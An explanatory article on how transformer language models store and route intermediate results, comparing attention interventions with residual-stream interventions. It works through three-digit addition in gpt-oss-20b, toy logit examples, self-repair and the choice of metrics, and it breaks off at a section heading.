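# Attention Weights and Residual-Stream Features: What Each Causes When a Language Model Reasons

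## How a transformer stores and moves information while it reasons

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It predicts the next small piece of a text and produces long answers by repeating that prediction. To answer a question that takes several steps, it must store intermediate results and move them to where the next step needs them. Researchers study how it does this by changing one quantity inside the model during a run and checking whether the answer changes. Most of these experiments change either the attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each earlier piece of the text, or the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps and updates for each piece. The two kinds of experiment often appear to give conflicting results about what causes an answer.

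In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) gave three-digit sums to gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI trained to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For 204 + 443, the model restates the question, splits 443 into 400, 40 and 3, and writes 204 + 400 = 604, then 604 + 40 = 644, then 644 + 3 = 647. It then gives 647 as its answer. Some trace of 644 must exist inside the network before the model writes the number down, and further traces may remain afterwards.

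### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the vocabulary of gpt-oss-20b has 201,088 entries. Each token occupies one position in the sequence. The network predicts the next token by running once over the sequence, which is called a forward pass.

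The model maintains a vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents that token (2,880 numbers in gpt-oss-20b). The vector then passes through the model's layers (24 in gpt-oss-20b), and each layer adds to it. The vector's value at one position after one layer is called a residual state. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the stream as "a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to". The stream encodes little more than the current token's identity in the first layer, but enough to predict the next token by the last layer.

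To make that prediction, the model multiplies the final residual state by a fixed "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. The answer position is the position from which the model predicts the answer.

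Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final state is the embedding plus the sum of every component's output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use this to split each logit into direct contributions, one per component. A component with a negligible direct contribution can still have a large effect on the logit, because later components take its output as input.

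A residual state holds many pieces of information at once. Researchers commonly treat it as a sum of simpler vectors, each of which has its own direction and represents one thing, and they call such a direction a feature. The Anthropic paper gives examples ranging from the part of speech of the current word to a particular entity, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the addition, one might look for a feature that represents a running total of 604.

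### What one layer computes

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from other positions. The second, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feedforward network), transforms whatever is now present at a single position. Write $x_i^{l}$ for the residual state at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $o_i^{h}$ for the output of attention head $h$, one of several attention units that work in parallel. Setting aside a rescaling step that precedes each part, the layer's update is

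$$u_i = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h o_i^{h}, \qquad x_i^{l} = u_i + \mathrm{MLP}(u_i).$$

The MLP takes only $u_i$ as input, so it cannot bring in anything from another position. In gpt-oss-20b, the MLP consists of 32 small networks, and a selector activates four of them for each token, but they still cannot bring in anything from another position.

An attention head begins by computing three vectors from residual states. With $x$ for the state that enters the layer, and with $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ for matrices that training has fixed, these are

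$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V.$$

The query $q_i$ belongs to the position that is collecting information. Every position $j$ from which it might collect has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The head compares the query with each key by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and the softmax converts the resulting scores into attention weights:

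$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in gpt-oss-20b. The sum runs only over positions up to and including $i$, so a position can read itself and earlier positions but never later ones. In most current models the head also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which makes the scores sensitive to distance. Finally, the head averages the values with these weights and maps the average back into the residual stream:

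$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O.$$

Suppose a head at the equals sign in "604 + 40 =" has scores of 4 for the position of 604, 2 for the position of 40 and 0 for the equals sign itself. If these were the only positions in view, the softmax would give weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The head's output would consist mostly of what its value matrix extracts from the residual state at 604.

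Real models differ from this scheme in small ways that matter to anyone who manipulates them. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 64 heads with separate queries, giving 1,536 attention patterns across the network, but only eight sets of keys and values, each shared by eight heads. Its layers alternate between full attention and a 128-token window, so half of them cannot attend to anything further back. Each head also has a learned extra term in the denominator of its softmax, so its weights can sum to less than one. OpenAI notes that this lets a head in effect read nothing.

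### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head's equations separate into two parts that share no matrices. The query and key matrices determine the attention weights, which set how much the head copies from each position. The value and output matrices determine what it copies. A head can therefore select a position because of one property and copy a different one. For example, it might select a number because the number follows a plus sign, then copy its size. Ferrando and colleagues write each pair of matrices as a single matrix, $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ for the query-key part and $W_V W_O$ for the value-output part.

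This separation also makes an attention weight alone a poor measure of influence. A position with a weight of 0.2 and a long value vector may add more to the residual stream than one with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector close to zero.

The most important fact for interpreting experiments is that attention computes its queries, keys and values from residual states and has no separate supply of information. Residual states can influence one another across positions only through attention, because every other operation in the forward pass works on one position at a time. Attention therefore routes content that the residual stream supplies, and it is a mistake to treat the two as rival stores, one of which must contain the reasoning. The content also affects the routing, since a feature that one layer writes into a residual state can change the keys and queries of a later layer.

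In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a passage arguing for a wrong option, and kept the questions on which the passage switched the model's answer from the correct option to that wrong one. In Llama 3, most of the effect ran through a single head in layer 17, which copied whichever option it attended to. One feature in the residual states at the option tokens steered the head's attention. The persuasive passage changed this feature, which changed the head's keys and moved its attention to the wrong option. Restoring only the head's attention weights to those of a run without persuasion raised the probability of the correct answer by 42.1 percentage points on average. Restoring the head's entire output raised it by 47.3 points.

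Both attention and a residual-stream feature can fairly be described as causes of the wrong answer. The feature acted through the attention weights, and the head's output went back into the residual stream, where later layers used it. Multiple-choice questions are much simpler than extended reasoning, and a route this compact may be unusual. But the equations imply that routing depends on content for every head in every transformer of this design.

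### Three ways for an intermediate result to persist

A model can keep an intermediate result available by carrying it to later layers at the same position, moving it to other positions through attention, or writing it out as text.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a feature that layer 8 writes is still part of the vector at layer 20 unless something in between has cancelled it by adding its opposite. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) states that this additive structure lets attention heads many layers later recover what an earlier layer wrote. The storage lasts only until the last layer, where the model uses the whole vector to choose a single token.

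Attention lets any later position read a result from the residual state at an earlier position, provided that some head gives weight to the earlier position. A token that copies the result this way and passes it on to later tokens is a relay token. Relay tokens matter in a model such as gpt-oss-20b, where half of the layers cannot directly access a question more than 128 tokens back.

In practice, later positions read earlier ones through the key-value cache. No position can read later ones, so a new token does not change the residual states, keys or values of the tokens before it. Software therefore computes the keys and values once and stores them. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) distinguishes two phases. In "prefill", the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores the keys and values of every layer. In "decode", it processes one new token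 at a time, adds that token's key and value to the cache, and compares its query with all the stored keys. Based on the dimensions OpenAI gives for gpt-oss-20b, each token adds 24,576 numbers to the cache if every layer keeps its entry.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the cache, despite its size, holds no information beyond what is in the residual stream. They removed the cache from six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters, recomputed keys and values from residual states, and got the same output token for token over 30 generated tokens. Layers with a limited window were the one complication, because reconstructing a key exactly in those layers also requires the token's position within the window.

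Their title nevertheless suggests more than the result shows. The residual states at *all* positions in a given layer together determine the output. This is true almost by definition before the first layer, since the embeddings simply encode the text. The result does not imply that the answer position already contains all the information needed for the answer at any particular layer, and until it does, attention has to bring in the rest from other positions.

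The remaining way for a result to persist is for the model to write it down. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe text generation as the repeated application of one function. If $S_k$ is the text so far and $M$ is the model, then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k),$$

where $\oplus$ means that the new token joins the end of the text. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory disappears every ten seconds and who can add one word to the board in each interval. Whatever this person wants to keep must go on the board. Levy and colleagues accordingly call the tokens the sole carrier of information from one cycle to the next. The cache is no exception in their view, since the model could rebuild it from the text.

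This is correct about what determines the output, but it is easy to overextend. The person in the room starts afresh each time, whereas a language model with a cache does not repeat its earlier work. A new token can directly read the residual states formed at earlier positions, including results that never appeared in the text. If the network has already computed 647 internally at the end of the question, later positions can read 647 from there, whatever the written steps contain. The text determines those residual states, but a person reading the text would not find the number in it.

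Writing a token lets a model use a late-layer result in its early layers, which attention alone does not allow. In a model with 24 layers, a result that first forms in layer 18 of one position is available to other positions only from layer 19 upwards, leaving six layers to process it further. If the model writes the result as a token, the next forward pass starts with that token's embedding and has all 24 layers ahead. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the chain of thought is the only path by which information can travel from later layers to earlier ones, so any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through it. Each token carries little information, since a choice among 201,088 tokens conveys at most about 17.6 bits, whereas the residual state behind that choice consists of 2,880 numbers.

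Some experimental designs remove the bottleneck. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes a model by Hao and colleagues that feeds its final residual state back into the first layer without turning it into a token. The argument about written text does not apply to such a model.

Even in an ordinary transformer, a written step records a result but not the computation that produced it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that derives each term from the earlier ones needs the first five to reach 42, but a reader cannot tell from the list how the program works. Another program might compute two terms at a time and write down only the second. Similarly, many internal procedures could produce the line 604 + 40 = 644, including one that never uses the written 604.

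### The sum 204 + 443, followed through

After writing "604 + 40 =", the model has to produce 644. For simplicity, this example treats each number as one token. The equals sign is the answer position for this step, and its residual stream starts as the embedding of an equals sign, which contains no information about either number.

In some layer, heads at the equals sign give large weights to the positions of 604 and 40 and add what they copy to the stream, so one residual state now contains both numbers. The MLPs in the following layers, which can use only that state, combine the numbers into features that represent 644. These features persist through the remaining layers, and the unembedding matrix converts them into a high logit for the token 644. This account is simplified. Trained models tend to spread such work over many heads and layers, and may do parts of it at other positions.

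The model then writes 644 and moves on to "644 + 3 =". At the new equals sign, heads can read the written token 644, which entered the network at the first layer. They can also read the upper layers of the previous equals sign, where the model formed the same number before writing it. The model may need neither, because 204 and 443 are still in the question, where the full-attention layers can reach them. Kang and colleagues chose three-digit addition because it is easy enough that the model may be able to find the answer without written steps, which leaves open whether it relies on the steps when they are there.

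To test this, they prepared 256 chains of thought in a uniform format, changed one digit in a number that a step depends on, and recorded what the model wrote next. In the sum above, for example, "604 + 40 =" might become "704 + 40 =", and a model that relies on the written number should then continue with 744. The model produced the altered result 39.3% of the time, averaged over the tested steps. When the finished sum was already in the text and the model only had to repeat it, it wrote the altered number in about half of the cases.

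Kang and colleagues conclude that, at least in the other half, the model had determined its answer independently of the chain of thought. This may be true, but the experiment does not establish it, because the rest of the chain was still intact and the model could have added 644 and 3 again from the written text.

Interventions inside the network raise the same difficulty. If researchers block attention from the answer position to the written 644, the model may still answer 647 because a relay token had already copied the number. Replacing the residual state at one position may have no effect because the heads that matter read that position in an earlier layer or read a different position. When an intervention on attention, a residual state or the written text does not change the answer, it could mean either that the model does not use that part in its reasoning or that it had another route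 to the same answer.

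## What each intervention changes, and what a null result means

Researchers intervene on a model by overwriting some internal quantity partway through a run and letting the model compute the rest using the new value. They then compare the output with that of a normal run. How to interpret a difference depends on which quantity they overwrote, what they replaced it with, and which other quantities they held at their original values.

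A necessity test removes something from a run that gives the answer of interest and checks whether the model still gives that answer. A sufficiency test inserts something into a run that gives a different answer and checks whether this alone produces the answer of interest. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses two small circuits to explain why these tests can disagree. If an output requires both A and B, removing either one destroys it, but inserting only one does not produce it. If either A or B is enough, inserting one produces the output, but removing only one leaves it unchanged. A necessity test can therefore miss components that substitute for each other, and a sufficiency test can miss components that work only together.

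### A worked example

Suppose a model has to choose between two answers, X and Y. For brevity, "the logit" in this example means the logit of X minus the logit of Y, so the model answers X when it is positive and Y when it is negative. The residual state at the answer position already contributes 0.5. One attention head then reads two earlier tokens: a reasoning step, with an attention weight of 0.6 and a value of +2, and a neutral token, with a weight of 0.4 and a value of 0. Real values are vectors, but here each is a single number, the amount it would add to the logit at a weight of one. The total is

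$$0.5 + 0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 0 = 1.7,$$

and the model answers X.

### Interventions on attention

Attention masking, also called knockout, stops information from moving directly from one position to another. Researchers usually do this by adding minus infinity to the relevant score before the softmax, which makes its exponential, and therefore its weight, zero. The softmax then divides by a smaller sum, so each remaining weight $a_{ij}$ grows to $a_{ij}/(1-a_{is})$, where $a_{is}$ is the masked position's original weight. In the example, the neutral token's weight rises from 0.4 to 1 and the logit falls to 0.5, but the model still answers X.

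Skipping an attention block is coarser because it removes the output of every head in a layer. No position can receive information from another position in that layer, and the residual states reach the MLP unchanged. Head ablation replaces the output of a single head. If the replacement is zero, the logit in the example is again 0.5. Mean ablation instead uses the head's average output over many texts. If this head adds 0.8 on average, the logit becomes 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, and the measured effect shrinks from 1.2 to 0.4, because mean ablation removes only the part of the output that is specific to this text. Resample ablation uses the head's output from a different text.

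Some procedures called "ablation" change a head's output without removing it. In what *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) calls head ablation, the head attends equally to all available positions and still copies from them. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the logit in the example would be 1.5.

None of these methods separates where a head attends from what it copies. To do that, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. Suppose they alter the reasoning step so that its value becomes −2. If they freeze the attention weights at 0.6 and 0.4, the logit is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 and the model answers Y. If they leave attention free, the alteration also changes the step's key, which may change its weight. If that weight falls to 0.1, the logit is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the model answers X again.

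An attention transplant does the reverse. It imposes the weights of a donor run and leaves the values alone. With the donor's weight of 0.1 on the original step, the logit is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The four combinations are:

| | Step's value is +2 | Step's value is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step's weight is 0.6 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Step's weight is 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Changing only the content lowers the logit by 2.4, and changing only the weights lowers it by 1.0. Changing both, as an ordinary run on the altered text would, lowers it by only 1.4. The separate effects don't add up to the joint effect because a head multiplies weights by values. Lowering the weight on the step hurts answer X when the step supports X but helps it when the step supports Y, so the effect of attention changes sign. Two research groups could each measure one of these effects correctly and disagree about how much attention matters.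 In real models the answer can depend almost entirely on the weights. In one experiment in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), restoring the weights alone brought back the original output in 71 of 72 cases.

### Interventions on content

Value replacement overwrites the value that a head copies from a position. It leaves the keys and queries unchanged, so the head's attention weights also stay the same, and the result in the example is −0.7, as with frozen attention. But value replacement changes what selected heads receive, whereas freezing attention allows a change anywhere upstream, including in the text, and prevents that change from redirecting attention.

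State patching replaces the whole residual state at one position after one layer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which takes three forward passes. The first runs the donor prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores its residual states. The second runs a closely matched prompt about the Colosseum, for which the model predicts "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but inserts one stored state at the same layer. If the prediction changes to "Paris", that state was sufficient to produce the donor's answer in this context, where the Colosseum prompt still supplies the information that the next word should be a city.

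Later layers compute both keys and values from the inserted state, so the attention weights can change. In the example, patching the state from the altered run into the step's position gives 0.3. State patching can test either sufficiency or necessity, depending on the direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses "denoising" for putting a state from the intact run into a corrupted one, which tests sufficiency, and "noising" for putting a corrupted state into the intact run, which tests necessity.

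A feature edit changes a residual state along one direction only. If $f$ is a vector of length one in that direction, the state $x$ contains the amount $x \cdot f$ of the feature. Setting this amount to $c$ gives

$$x' = x + (c - x \cdot f)\,f.$$

Setting $c = 0$ removes the feature, and setting $c$ to the donor's amount swaps it. Both edits leave everything at right angles to $f$ unchanged. In the example, an edit that reverses the step's content gives −0.7 if the head's keys don't depend on that direction and 0.3 if they do. An edit can also change the answer by acting along a direction that the model does not normally use.

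| Intervention | What changes | What stays as it was | What it tests | Logit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | Chosen weights go to zero and the others grow | Queries, keys and values in that layer | Necessity of a direct connection | 0.5 |
| Skipping an attention block | Output of all heads in a layer | States entering the layer | Necessity of all reading in that layer | 0.5 |
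| Head ablation | Output of one head | Other heads in the layer | Necessity of the head | 0.5 (zero) or 1.3 (mean) |
| Attention freezing | Text, state or value | Attention weights | Sufficiency of content without rerouting | −0.7 |
| Attention transplant | Attention weights | Values in that layer | Sufficiency of routing | 0.7 |
| Value replacement | What a head copies | The head's weights | Necessity or sufficiency of the copied content | −0.7 |
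| State patching | Whole state at one position and layer | Earlier layers, and other positions in that layer | Necessity or sufficiency, depending on direction | 0.3 |
| Feature edit | One direction in a state | The rest of that state | Necessity (removing) or sufficiency (adding) | −0.7 or 0.3 |

### How an important step can seem to have no effect

Masking the step in the example reduces the model's preference for X from 1.7 to 0.5, so the answer stays the same. A researcher who counts only changed answers would record no effect. Measuring the change in preference would reveal the effect, but other problems would remain.

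Suppose the neutral token is a relay that read the step in an earlier layer and now also holds a value of +2. The logit is 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.5. If researchers mask the step, all the weight moves to the relay, and the logit is still 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 2.5. They could not detect the masking from the output, even though everything the head delivered came from the step. The logits match exactly because the relay's weight is rescaled to 1. If researchers instead set the step's weight to zero after the softmax and did not rescale the others, the logit would fall to 1.3. To expose the dependence fully, they would also have to stop the relay from reading the step in the earlier layers.

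Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, found this limit in a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. They masked the answer position's attention to the question in all 36 layers. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points when the question came right before the answer, but did not fall when the question came before the image. They point out that the question was still in the prompt and that tokens between it and the answer had already attended to it, so the test measures only the effect of direct attention to the question. Their other measurements support this, because placing the question before the image shifted the residual states of the image tokens towards concepts relevant to the question. The null result therefore does not mean that the question was irrelevant.

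Information may also have moved before the layer being tested. A head in an earlier layer could have copied the 0.5 from the step to the answer position, and masking the current head would then leave it in place. State patching has the same weakness. Nanda gives the example of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". The information about who is giving sits at the second "John" in the early layers and moves to the last token around layers 7 and 8. Patching the second "John" flips the answer before those layers and has almost no effect after them.

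Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces several of these difficulties to the logic of the tests. Most interventions rest on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Philosophers have long known that this idea fails when causes are redundant. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it, then by this criterion neither rock broke it. Mueller calls this overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Billy's rock makes a difference only if Suzy's is removed.

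Mueller's other example concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have lived without the boulder. The worked example has the same structure when attention is free. Reversing the step changes the attention weights, and those weights keep the answer at X, as it would have been without the reversal. Someone who only compared the answers with and without the reversal would miss both the change in the weights and the weights' effect on the answer.

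To find redundant causes, Mueller recommends removing a component when it is active and also injecting its activity when it is not. He concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. Contributions usually add, so each has some measurable effect of its own, which is a good reason to expect continuous measurements to reveal many redundant components. This reasoning applies less well to attention masking, because attention averages what it reads. Shifting weight between two tokens that hold the same value has no effect.

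### Self-repair

Redundant routes exist before an intervention, but later components can also change their output in response to it and offset the damage. Researchers detect this self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect (what its own output adds to the logit) with its total effect (how much the logit changes when they remove the component and let the rest of the network react). One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a component also removes its input to later components.

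McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite in most layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. MLPs near the end of the network, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes made up about 70% of the drop in the logit. In the worked example, recovering 70% of the drop would leave the logit at 1.34 after head ablation instead of 0.5.

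McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a method that disables parts of the network at random during training and so favors backups. This ruled out dropout, an earlier explanation, as a general cause of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then found incomplete, noisy self-repair across several model families after removing individual heads on ordinary training text.

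Self-repair can hide most of the effect of removing a whole group of heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the sentence about Mary and John in GPT-2 Small, where three heads are mainly responsible for copying the correct name to the output. Removing all three changes the logit difference between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also proved that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every test of individual components in the intact model. To find such backups, they measure each candidate with the main heads present and again with them removed, and look for components whose importance grows.

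The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a different picture, in which the compensating components are counterweights that are at work all along. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons gradually. At a dose of +1 it had its normal strength, at 0 it did not distinguish true from false, and at −1 it matched the opposite verdict. A component that switches on should stay flat and then jump. Most of the 81 downstream directions they examined instead changed in proportion to the dose:

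$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

$E_r$ is the support that component $r$ gives to the verdict, $\lambda$ is the dose, and $\text{own}_r$ is the component's support at a dose of zero. A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, meaning its support falls as the dose rises. Of the 68 directions with a reliable slope, 52 were counterweights. Removing the main signal also removes their opposition, which looks like repair from the outside.

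Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose effect on words about truth or falsity could be read from the model's parameters, so the share of counterweights may differ for other directions. But their account fits what happens in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers routinely reverse part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. When they varied how strongly the earlier layer contributed, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Much of what researchers call self-repair may therefore be ordinary regulation that an ablation disturbs.

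How much damage self-repair can hide depends on the model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared Pythia models after removing the heads that retrieve the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, with the direct loss matched at 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered slightly more than the full loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. The models differed mainly because the small one had heads that normally suppress the retrieved name, and these suppressed it less once the retrieval heads were gone. The large model had much less of this suppression to begin with. On this task at least, a null result from a small model is weaker evidence that a component does not matter than one from a large model.

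### How an unimportant component can seem to have an effect

A changed answer can also mislead, because the intervention may put the model in a state it never enters by itself. In the worked example, suppose the step's value always lies between −2 and +2 in normal runs, and the model gives an altered step a weight of 0.1. Then no value in the normal range can change the answer to Y. If researchers set the value to −20, however, the logit becomes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and the model answers Y.

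*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many standard interventions move a model's internal states away from their natural range. In some of its constructed examples, the intervention activates a hidden pathway and produces exactly the behaviour the researchers expected, so the result appears to confirm their hypothesis.

Setting an output to zero is often not neutral. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. The value that carries no information about truth is 4. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, setting the neuron to zero on a true statement is a dose of −4, well past the −1 that corresponds to a false statement. Averages can also be unnatural. Mueller repeats an example of Nanda's in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, a combination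 that never occurs.

Researchers can reduce the problem by inserting states from real runs on closely matched texts, although a state that is natural in one run may still not fit with the other states in another. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching results include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and the inserted state. Luo and colleagues instead trained a second model on normal internal states and used it to make altered states resemble normal ones.

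Large drops in performance need particular caution, because the intervention may have stopped the model from working altogether. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) set the outputs of roughly five to ten heads to zero in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing heads associated with trivia questions brought the model's score to zero on all four benchmarks, three of which are competition mathematics. Removing the heads they had linked to reasoning lowered scores by only a few points on some of the benchmarks. The model probably needs the trivia heads to produce coherent text of any kind, so the drop to zero is not good evidence that those heads do the mathematics.

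### Choosing what to measure

The simplest metric is the share of answers that the intervention changes. It is easy to understand and matches what users see, but it doesn't capture effects too small to change the answer.

The logit difference, which the worked example uses, has no such threshold. Because the components' contributions to the logits roughly add up, researchers can compare and add effects on this scale. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as the model's recognition that the next word should be a name, so it can miss damage that lowers both together. Nanda also warns about the baseline. If the original run has a logit difference of 3 and the corrupted run has −3, an intervention that destroys all information brings the difference to 0, which counts as 50% recovery on a scale from −3 to 3.

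Probabilities distort the size of effects. If X and Y are the only options, masking the step in the example lowers the logit from 1.7 to 0.5 and the probability of X from 0.85 to 0.62. A drop of the same size, from 6 to 4.8, would lower the probability by less than 0.01. *How to use and interpret activation patching* therefore recommends using at least one continuous metric that is roughly linear in the logits.

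Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over possible next tokens before and after the intervention. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the two probabilities of token $t$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical, so it detects changes that a comparison of two answers would miss. In the example, masking the step gives a divergence of 0.12, and reversing its value with frozen attention gives 0.56. But the divergence doesn't show whether the model became more or less confident in X. Raising the logit from 1.7 to about 3.3, which makes the model more confident, also gives 0.12. In a long text, the divergence also includes changes in wording that don't affect the reasoning.

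The choice of outcome measure matters for written reasoning, where the outcome may be a whole sentence. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove earlier steps from the text and measure the change in the log probability of the later sentence that the model wrote. An older method masks each step and computes the KL divergence at every token of the later sentence. Log probability measures how likely the model still is to write that sentence, while KL divergence measures any change in its predictions. Removing a step from the text is also a stronger intervention than masking the answer position's attention to it. Because the model processes the shortened text afresh, no relay token can hold a copy of the missing step unless later text repeats it.

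### Comparing with a matched control

Almost any intervention does some harm, so an effect means little until researchers compare it with the effect of the same kind and size of intervention elsewhere. When Abhinandan and colleagues masked random spans of text as long as the question, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, compared with 5.6 points when they masked the question itself.

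The control does not always show a clear difference. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) tested a model that runs its layers several times over on short programs made of two interleaved chains of assignments, and measured how many lines the model could follow. With three passes through the layers, it followed 17.1 lines. Masking its attention to earlier lines of the relevant chain reduced this to 12.8, and masking an equally large random selection from both chains reduced it to 14.1, with overlapping margins of error. Most of the drop therefore came from losing so many connections at once, and the result is not strong evidence that the model reads the relevant lines. With four passes the difference was clear, at 17.3 lines after masking the relevant chain and 22.5 after masking the random selection.

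Feature edits need random directions as a control. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) edited one direction in gpt-oss that was meant to affect attention sinks. These are tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever their content. On 30 new prompts, the edit changed the average strength of the sinks by 0.056. The median effect of 64 random directions was −0.003.

A control matched only for size can be too lenient. In the worked example, masking the step removes 60% of the head's attention. A random token might receive only 1%, so masking it would have little effect even if the model were sensitive to any large loss of attention. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control in their search for backup heads. From 5,000 random groups of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the real group in depth, damage to the task and overall disturbance of the output. They then removed each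 group and checked whether their method could pick out the known backups. The method ranked a backup above another head about 94% of the time when they removed the real group and about 40% of the time when they removed the matched groups, where chance would give 50%.

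## Experiments that remove attention at particular layers

Whether disabling attention changes a model's answer depends heavily on the layer. Models with 6 to 8 billion parameters usually need attention in the early and middle layers, but disabling it in the last third often doesn't change their answers to simple factual questions. Answers to arithmetic problems and questions that combine several facts are more likely to change. Which layers are critical also varies between models and depends on exactly what the researchers disable.

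### Masking a window of layers

The layer-by-layer method comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). They gave incomplete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" to GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). For each model, they kept about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly, in this example with "Apple". They then masked attention from the last position to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the words expressing the relation ("is owned by").

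Geva and colleagues masked attention in several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because the information might already have crossed in a lower layer. They then moved this window up the network. Using a window makes the test more sensitive but less precise, since a drop could come from any of the layers it covers. Masking also cannot undo copying that took place below the window, a limitation they call information leakage.

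Masking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Masking the relation in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. This order held even when the relation came before the subject in the sentence. So the last position receives the relation first and then uses it to retrieve the right fact from the subject's position.

The model moves the fact in these layers but produces it elsewhere. Before the transfer, the residual state at the last subject token already contains a lot of information associated with the subject. When Geva and colleagues set the outputs of early MLPs at that token to zero in GPT-2, the share of related words that they could read from the state fell by about 88%. Setting attention outputs to zero lowered it by less than 30%. Attention then selected from this content. When an attention layer delivered the correct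 answer, that answer ranked first in the layer's output, but about 1,000th on average among the words readable from the subject's state.

### Replacing, freezing and skipping

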